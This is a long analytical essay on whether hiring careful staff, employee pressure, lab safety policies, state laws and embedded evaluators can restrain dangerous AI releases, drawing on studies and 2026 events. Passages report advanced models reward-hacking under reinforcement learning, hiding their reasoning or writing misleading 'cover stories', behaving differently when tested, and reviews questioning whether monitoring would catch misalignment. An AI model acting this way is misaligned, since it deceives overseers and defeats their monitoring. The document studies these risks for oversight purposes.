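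1 + 0.37 + 0.37² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 1.59

By that estimate, preventing one case would indirectly prevent another 0.59 cases. This figure rests on the assumption that the influence passes from person to person without weakening, which is probably too simple.

This is good evidence that individuals matter and that their behaviour depends on their colleagues. Its main weakness is that the records include only misconduct that was detected. A branch that takes in advisers with bad records may attract closer scrutiny, which would uncover more cases even if behaviour had not changed. New colleagues may also bring a branch manager or local sales habits, so branch-level processes could explain part of the effect.

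Chalfin and Kaplan (2021), in *How many complaints against police officers can be abated by incapacitating a few "bad apples"?*, used Chicago police records to estimate how much dismissing the worst offenders would reduce misconduct. They simulated removing the 10 per cent of officers with the highest predicted risk and replacing them with officers from the middle of the range. Use-of-force incidents would have fallen by only about 4 to 6 per cent over ten years.

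The reduction is small partly because the replacements would use force too. If the riskiest tenth of officers would be responsible for 15 per cent of incidents, and their replacements for 10 per cent, replacing them all would prevent 5 per cent of incidents. It is also hard to predict which officers are the riskiest, as it was for the researchers who tried to identify accident-prone workers in advance.

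The Chicago result comes from a simulation, so nobody has observed what such a purge would do. The remaining officers might behave better because they feared dismissal, or they might report less about each other. Bad officers might also influence their colleagues, as bad advisers do. But multiplying a direct effect of 4 to 6 per cent by 1.59 would still give only about 6 to 10 per cent.

### Where selection worked

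Selection seems to achieve least when an organisation removes ordinary staff and leaves their jobs unchanged. The police simulation is the clearest example. NUMMI rejected few of the old workers who kept applying, and still produced far better cars than General Motors had with a similar workforce. NASA changed its leaders but still had a second disaster, although nobody knows how it would have done under the original leaders.

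People mattered more when their position let them affect many others. NUMMI's managers decided whether to keep the no-layoffs promise that made workers willing to suggest more efficient methods. NASA's tile expert influenced what senior managers believed about the wing. Advisers with a history of misconduct appear to have influenced their coworkers. A lab that wants to select for good judgment would probably gain more from choosing its team leaders and release managers carefully than from screening every applicant a little harder.

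Selection also requires a way to tell who is good. New York has published death rates for individual heart surgeons, calculated over three years at a time, and MDedge reports that surgeons with lower grades were more likely to retire or stop practising. A surgeon who does about 130 bypass operations a year with a 3 per cent death rate would lose about four patients a year, and a surgeon with twice that rate would lose about eight. Luck can easily hide that difference in a single year. Over three years the expected numbers are about 12 and 24, which are much easier to tell apart.

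Lab employees have no comparable record. A manager can count how many tests someone ran, but not how many catastrophes their judgment prevented. If three years of data on patient deaths are barely enough to grade a surgeon, a lab is unlikely to learn who judges danger best from a few releases that ended well.

### From cars and patients to AI labs

The production system Toyota brought to California had already worked in Japan. NUMMI is therefore strong evidence that a proven system can work with an inherited workforce, but a frontier lab has no proven system to import for models that nobody has built before. Toyota's workers could see most defects within minutes, so they quickly learned whether a change had helped. Many AI risks are more like the injuries that built up slowly and that workers hesitated to report, and NUMMI did no better than average on those.

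The study of surgeons applies more directly to AI labs recruiting experienced safety researchers from each other, as Anthropic did when it hired Jan Leike and John Schulman from OpenAI. If researchers resemble surgeons, some of their effectiveness will depend on knowing their colleagues, the software and the people who have to approve a decision. A lab that hired a rival's best safety researcher might then get less than it expected at first. Huckman and Pisano warn that their result may be weaker in other kinds of work. A researcher who brings knowledge that the new lab lacks could be more valuable there than at the old one.

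Bypass deaths and police complaints are also sums of individual staff members' results, while an organisation-wide disaster is not. If a hospital replaces one dangerous surgeon, that surgeon's future patients are safer even if everyone else works exactly as before. At NASA, by contrast, people in several centres relied on the same belief that foam was a maintenance problem. Replacing one of them would have helped only if the new person could have changed the others' minds. Of the five cases, Columbia is the closest to the AI failures that most worry people, but it has the least data.

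How much dismissals could reduce a lab's risk depends on whether a few people account for much of it. Suppose that 990 of a lab's 1,000 employees each have a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of helping a thief take the model's weights, and the other ten each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The total risk is about 2 per cent a year, and the ten account for half of it. If the lab could identify those ten and replace them with people like the other 990, the risk would fall to about 1 per cent, a far better result than in the police simulation. If the 2 per cent risk came instead from a flawed safety test that all 1,000 employees trust, replacing any ten of them with people who also trust the test would leave the risk unchanged.

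## Whether staff, leaders or the law can stop a release

Replacing staff also changes little if nobody acts on what the new people notice. Premise 2 is that staff judgment shapes what an organisation does. To stop a dangerous release, somebody has to notice the danger, say so, and either have the authority to stop the work or persuade someone who does. Thiokol's engineers saw the danger and warned of it the night before the Challenger launch, but they didn't have the authority to stop the launch and couldn't persuade those who did.

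Suppose a lab's staff notice 80 per cent of its dangerous models, speak up about half of those they notice, and stop a fifth of the releases they object to. They would stop 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8 per cent, of the dangerous releases. If better hiring meant that staff noticed 96 per cent of the dangerous models, they would stop 9.6 per cent. If their objections instead succeeded twice as often, they would stop 16 per cent, and probably more, because people are more willing to speak up when they expect it to work. Careful hiring may therefore do little to make a lab safer if the lab ignores its staff's objections.

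### How OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. Few chief executives in the industry faced a stronger formal check. But the directors gave employees almost no evidence for their decision.

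Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the directors resigned and he returned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The employees used their power to restore Altman and remove most of the directors who had fired him, not to stop, delay or change a model. Many were loyal to Altman or angry about the unexplained firing, but they also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

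It is uncertain whether the employees made OpenAI less safe. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the company and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If Toner is right, the employees removed directors who were trying to oversee safety, though most employees could not have known this.

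The threat worked partly because employees could see how many colleagues had signed and expected jobs at Microsoft if OpenAI collapsed. An engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous model usually doesn't know whether colleagues will join or whether another job is available.

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. This is a clear case of staff ending work they thought was wrong, but the contract brought in a tiny part of Google's income, and a lab would lose far more by holding back its best model.

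### Letters from employees

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who go public when other routes have failed. They did not ask for the authority to stop a release. Some of their requests have since appeared in company policies and in law.

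A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that leads to stronger AI systems. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories wanted the world to have a way to slow the whole industry if needed, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

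The Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车*, traced the letter to the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier. It contrasted the letter, which people building the models had signed, with a 2023 call for a pause that Elon Musk had led from outside the leading labs.

Many of their leaders had also signed the letter, which makes it weak evidence that staff influence their leaders. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both their companies endorsed it. The signatories also made no demand of any lab. They argued that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, so they addressed the government. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like labs to start designing such arrangements voluntarily.

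Meta is a better test, because its leaders disagreed. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed. According to Huxiu, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly argued the same day that predictions of doom and centralised control were more dangerous. If the chief scientist could not persuade the chief executive by signing, a junior researcher probably could not either. Other critics suspected that companies afraid of losing their lead wanted regulation to change the rules.

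Some of what the signatories wanted began to happen in the autumn. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and several companies signed a safety accord at the White House. But these steps also followed the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so it is impossible to tell how much the letter contributed.

### What insiders told Axios

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed they could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described these fears. Some insiders thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

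One danger the sources described comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can also teach it to cheat when cheating earns a higher reward. Researchers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story". Several employees told Mills that executives did not understand how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits before safety.

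The views of two dozen sources don't show what proportion of staff agree with them, since not all the sources were employees and worried people are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. The report does show that people close to the work had noticed dangers and were willing to describe them. Some may have gone to the press after failing to persuade their managers, while others may simply have wanted to add public pressure.

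An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pre-training, the first stage of building a model, to improve security. These delays are the most concrete evidence in either reply. They show that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes slow a project, but not whether they did so because staff objected.

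Some leaders say they share their staff's fears. Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. If executives already agree that the work is dangerous and continue because of their rivals, another warning from staff is unlikely to change their minds.

Cancelling a release would also leave some of the danger in place. One option under discussion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies, but Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. Someone who could only block releases could not have prevented that attack. Anthropic's spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

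### Who approves a release

Each lab's safety framework sets out how the lab will test its models for dangerous abilities and respond to them. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI has since added further reviews before release.

| Lab | Who decides | Allowance for what rivals do |
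|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on the risk from rivals' models | Anthropic does not commit to its strictest recommendations unless rivals do the same or it has a clear lead |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group. The board can reverse the decision | OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without them |
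| Google DeepMind | Internal governance committees | Its use of the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |

No ordinary employee at any of the three labs can halt a release, whereas even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can halt flights. Decision-makers at all three also have a good deal of discretion. Each lab sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but people inside the company decide whether a model has reached them and whether the safeguards are good enough.

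Anthropic does help its staff notice and report dangers. It promises to share unredacted risk reports with staff who have regular security clearance. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously and can bypass the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives a quarterly summary and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a serious safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect people who report breaches against retaliation, and not to use agreements that would stop them raising safety concerns in public.

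But this channel is for reporting breaches of the policy. Suppose an employee thinks a model is too dangerous, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have read the risk report, followed every step and decided to go ahead. Like NASA's booster team, they have followed every rule, so the employee can raise a disagreement but has no breach to report.

### Anthropic's revised policy

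Anthropic's safety policy is the best-documented test of whether a lab's written promises restrain its leaders. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised stricter safeguards whenever its models reached certain levels of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer, in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, quotes a line describing the system as one that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

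On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry include protecting model weights against theft by most governments' spies. Anthropic promises to keep its existing safeguards, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and publish a "roadmap" of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

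Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a good case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet done the same. Neither promise would apply in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is also when production pressure would be greatest.

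In the new policy, Anthropic argues that a careful company that paused alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also said in announcing the revision that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. By the time a long laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available. Government action had been slow, and experts considered the highest standard of security for model weights impossible at the time.

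Williams and Freund give a further justification in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which is that a company that must pause when it reaches a threshold has a reason not to admit reaching it. They also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but a footnote in the second and later versions let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

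Critics answered that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such commitments from any lab were worthless. Williams and Freund at first feared that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. They became more positive on closer study, because Anthropic had lowered none of its existing safeguards and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

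The argument about rivals depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose that going ahead would add 4 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and that pausing would let a careless rival take the lead, raising the rival's contribution from 5 points to 8. Pausing would remove 4 points and add 3, so it would be safer. If the rival's contribution rose to 10 points instead, going ahead would be safer. The argument may be right in a particular case, but the company making the estimate earns more money if it decides to go ahead.

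### Did the standard bend?

Barkett and colleagues proposed comparing each change in a lab's policy with the events around it, and the history on Anthropic's policy page (2026) makes this possible. Three changes deserve attention:

- **October 2024.** The company disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months.
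- **May 2025.** Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security standard had to cover. It put that standard into effect the same month.
- **February 2026.** On 10 February Anthropic announced that its latest model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

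In each case the company relaxed a requirement that it had just missed, would soon have to meet, or was struggling to show did not yet apply. That pattern fits normalization of deviance, but each change also has a reasonable explanation. For example, longer intervals may allow better tests, and Anthropic had already decided to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its new models without waiting for the threshold.

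The company also tightened some rules. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and has had to approve the reviewer. In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded that the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, reaching one of its goals nearly three months early. This is modest evidence that a lab can pursue non-binding targets, but reaching this research goal did not require the company to give up a release.

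The remaining threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, had its first real test in November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model probably did not. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the research is heading.

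Under version 3.0, reaching this threshold commits Anthropic to more security research, closer monitoring of its own development work and outside review of its risk reports, but does not by itself require a pause. Declaring the threshold early fits Williams and Freund's claim that the old policy discouraged such admissions. The setting could also explain it, because a company that hides a serious risk from investors can face lawsuits. One announcement is not enough to tell which mattered more.

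### What three state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, or 0.2 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold.

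The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk. It must let them report anonymously within the company and tell them every month what it is doing about their report. Other employees who report the same danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

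New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes similar duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, who will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines will reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Both states also have general whistleblower laws that protect employees who report substantial dangers to public health or safety.

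These provisions mostly help people notice dangers and speak about them. Whistleblower protection makes it safer for a worried tester to talk, and an audit may find something the staff missed. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong. None of these measures lets the tester or auditor veto a release, and under California's law the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

Requiring a company to follow its own framework makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. It might therefore be legal for Anthropic to break a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

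The federal accord that companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is an even weaker legal restraint. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises part of its terms as "police yourselves". President Trump and the companies called it "morally binding", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

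### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators have traditionally tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Much of the risk depends on the lab's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can judge those controls by testing the model alone. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside labs with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the attack supports its point about timing.

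In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership under which embedded evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will test its models and safeguards. The company says embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to employees. It acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what these evaluators may see or how they should report it. In October, Anthropic gave similar access to a team from METR, which will publish its own risk assessments.

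The main difficulty is the evaluators' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. But Anthropic will pay Accenture, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also kept the right to require six METR staff to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A lab has legitimate secrets, such as details that would help someone attack its systems, but outsiders cannot check that a redaction hides only those.

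*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a fuller system. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between a lab and an audit firm, and work on standard terms so that labs could not shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise them, as one does for the auditors of American companies' accounts. The audits would cover security, models used internally and how a lab makes safety decisions.

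The proposal grades audits on four levels, by how much confidence they justify. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs, requires more access to confidential information and relies less on what the company says. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the lab only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit in 2028 under the Illinois law may therefore still depend partly on the honesty of the people being audited. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from a larger market for audits.

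Embedded evaluators could still strengthen staff judgment. An employee who has failed to convince a manager could explain the problem to someone who understands it and does not depend on that manager for promotion. However, an evaluator who can only publish a report can warn about a release but, like the employee, cannot stop it.

### Discretion or binding rules

The best argument for leaving decisions to labs is that rules go out of date. A Lawfare article warns that many bills treat AI as a fixed technology and define it in ways that may not fit future models. For example, if researchers find a more efficient way to train models, a dangerous one could fall below California's limit of 10²⁶ calculations. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

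Regular revision would solve part of this problem, and California's law already requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year. Writing a good rule is harder when nobody knows what to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a regulatory proposal from OpenAI for explaining in detail how federal law would override state laws while giving far less detail about the measurements, thresholds and independent assessors the system would depend on.

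The argument for binding rules is that leaders who can use their discretion may give way when it matters most. An Anthropic board member defended the 2026 revision by saying that the company did not want to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the Greek story, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer onto the rocks. The image therefore suits the critics better than the company. But Anthropic knew less about the dangers ahead than Odysseus did. When it wrote its first policy in 2023, it had to guess which abilities would be dangerous and how to measure them.

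Separating rules about technical standards from rules about who decides would resolve much of the disagreement. A rule naming a particular test of biological knowledge may be useless within a year, but a requirement that a lab convince somebody independent before a release would last much longer, because that person could change the tests. Similarly, only technical experts in the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme can approve exceptions to its rules.

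In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His support for outside control is notable because the legislation would limit his own discretion, though it would also limit his competitors'.

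An outside authority could also make mistakes, such as blocking a model that would have helped defenders repair software before criminals attacked it, or approving a dangerous one because its experts trusted the same flawed test as the lab. OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss their chief executive but lost it within days because they could not persuade the staff. An official with a legal veto would not depend on the staff's support in the same way, and worried employees could take their concerns to someone with the power to stop the release.

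## How accurate staff are about their own lab's risks

Labs sometimes use their employees' opinions as evidence that a model is safe. Outside evaluators have since checked some of those opinions, which allows a direct test of premise 1, that careful people judge danger better.

### Sixteen people and one question

By early 2026 Anthropic's models could pass most of the company's tests of whether they could do research on their own, an ability that might speed up the development of still more powerful models. Since the tests no longer settled the question, Anthropic asked its staff. It reported their answers in the *System Card* (2026) released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and relied on them in a risk report the same month.

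METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and 11 people chose it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

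One of the five had never answered the question directly. METR pointed out that an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

The lowest option also covered too wide a range. If all 15 had thought the chance was 40 per cent, they would have ticked the same box as people who thought it was zero. METR recommended adding an option below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any figure.

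Contacting only the five was also a problem, because it could make the result more reassuring even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose two of the five had misread the question and seemed too worried, while two of the other 11 had misread it and seemed not worried enough. The follow-up would correct only the first two mistakes. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

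Anthropic had also told staff at the start that their answers would help rule a stricter safety level in or out, and had labelled the key table as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see". The sample of 16 people was small. If 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, up to 17 per cent of their colleagues could still have disagreed, at 95 per cent confidence.

In its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided "little evidence" about the overall risk. METR would probably have rejected the claim that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the claim because neither its own tests nor months of public use had shown any sign that the model could automate research. So the employees were probably right about Opus 4.6, but outsiders had little reason to believe them based on the survey alone.

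METR also raised an objection that later events made more important. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of the research, progress might become dramatically faster without any model replacing a researcher. The answers to Anthropic's question would not have shown this. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process for making such decisions was breaking down.

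### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR doubted the survey partly because of its own earlier experiment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI for each one.

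The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 per cent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent.

The slowdown did not appear in newer data that METR (2026) reported in February. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, although both margins of error included zero. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers kept tasks out of the experiment that they no longer wanted to do without AI.

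The first trial is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge what a tool does for their work, but it does not show that the Opus 4.6 survey was too reassuring. Someone who overrates AI's help should be more likely to say that a model could replace a researcher, which was the alarming answer. That error would have pushed answers in the opposite direction from the reassuring wording, and nobody knows which had more effect.

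### Twelve times faster, or twice

Anthropic's staff made a much bolder estimate of their own speed in October 2026. They voted with emoji in informal polls on how much the company's most capable internal model helped them, and their average answer was that it made them about 12 times faster at their own work (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR, which was studying the company at the time, treated the polls as very loose evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates instead that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

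Those two figures measure different things. An engineer may write an experiment 12 times faster and still have to wait for a computer to run it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research:

Rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, multiplying labour by 12 would speed up progress by 12^0.55, or about 3.9 times. To double the pace of progress through labour alone, staff would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. METR's comparison also starts from a period when employees already had some help from AI. So the staff probably overestimated, but by much less than comparing 12 with 2 would suggest.

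Staff estimates held up better in an earlier dispute. Anthropic had published a staff-reported estimate that its Mythos model made employees four times as productive, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up of their labour very unlikely. On the formula above, a fourfold increase would make progress 2.1 times as fast, close to what METR found some months later with newer models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

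Outside forecasters had also been cautious. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (which counts better methods as well as more chips) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave it 8 per cent. Those forecasts may prove reasonable, but outsiders who discounted everything the labs' employees told them would have been badly prepared for November's findings.

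### What METR saw and what readers could see

METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and says METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied staffing figures, computing power, staff surveys and test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

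The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and its team did not all agree.

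Staff disagreed about what caused the acceleration. One told METR that AI let people try many ideas they would once have skipped, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic would have bought more computing power to keep its faster researchers supplied. The attribution problem arises again here because labour and computing power each achieve little without the other.

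Readers cannot settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers speed up. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR had reported almost no important redactions in its spring pilot with four companies. Readers of an outside check like November's therefore have to trust a few evaluators instead of the lab's staff, though the evaluators learned much of what they know from those staff.

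METR did find a difference between Anthropic's private and public accounts of how much AI had sped up its research. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up but said that its research pace had not yet doubled. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speed-up of just below two times. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

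Anthropic's safety policy requires extra precautions at a level of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Staff seem to have judged the matter fairly well in the private version of the report, but the public version left out most of their uncertainty.

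### Right for a reason that may not last

METR's October review concerned a different risk, that Anthropic's models might pursue their own aims and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August called this risk low. It argued that the models were unlikely to be able to do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm.

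Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They thought the company's evidence was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

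The review was fairly brief and used only the internal report as evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed passages, but did neither. Since two of the company's three arguments did little to persuade the reviewers, their agreement is only weak evidence that staff can judge whether a model is aligned. Staff may have been right because the model posed little hazard, which becomes less likely as models become more capable.

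Staff can also be wrong about safeguards that nobody has checked recently. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the same document, notes that the company discovered an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous content. Anthropic then raised its earlier rating of chemical and biological risk. Careful employees had presumably given the first rating in good faith, assuming the classifier was working.

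### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with fixed rules for more than 70 years. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a patient would improve or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did as well or better in almost all of them.

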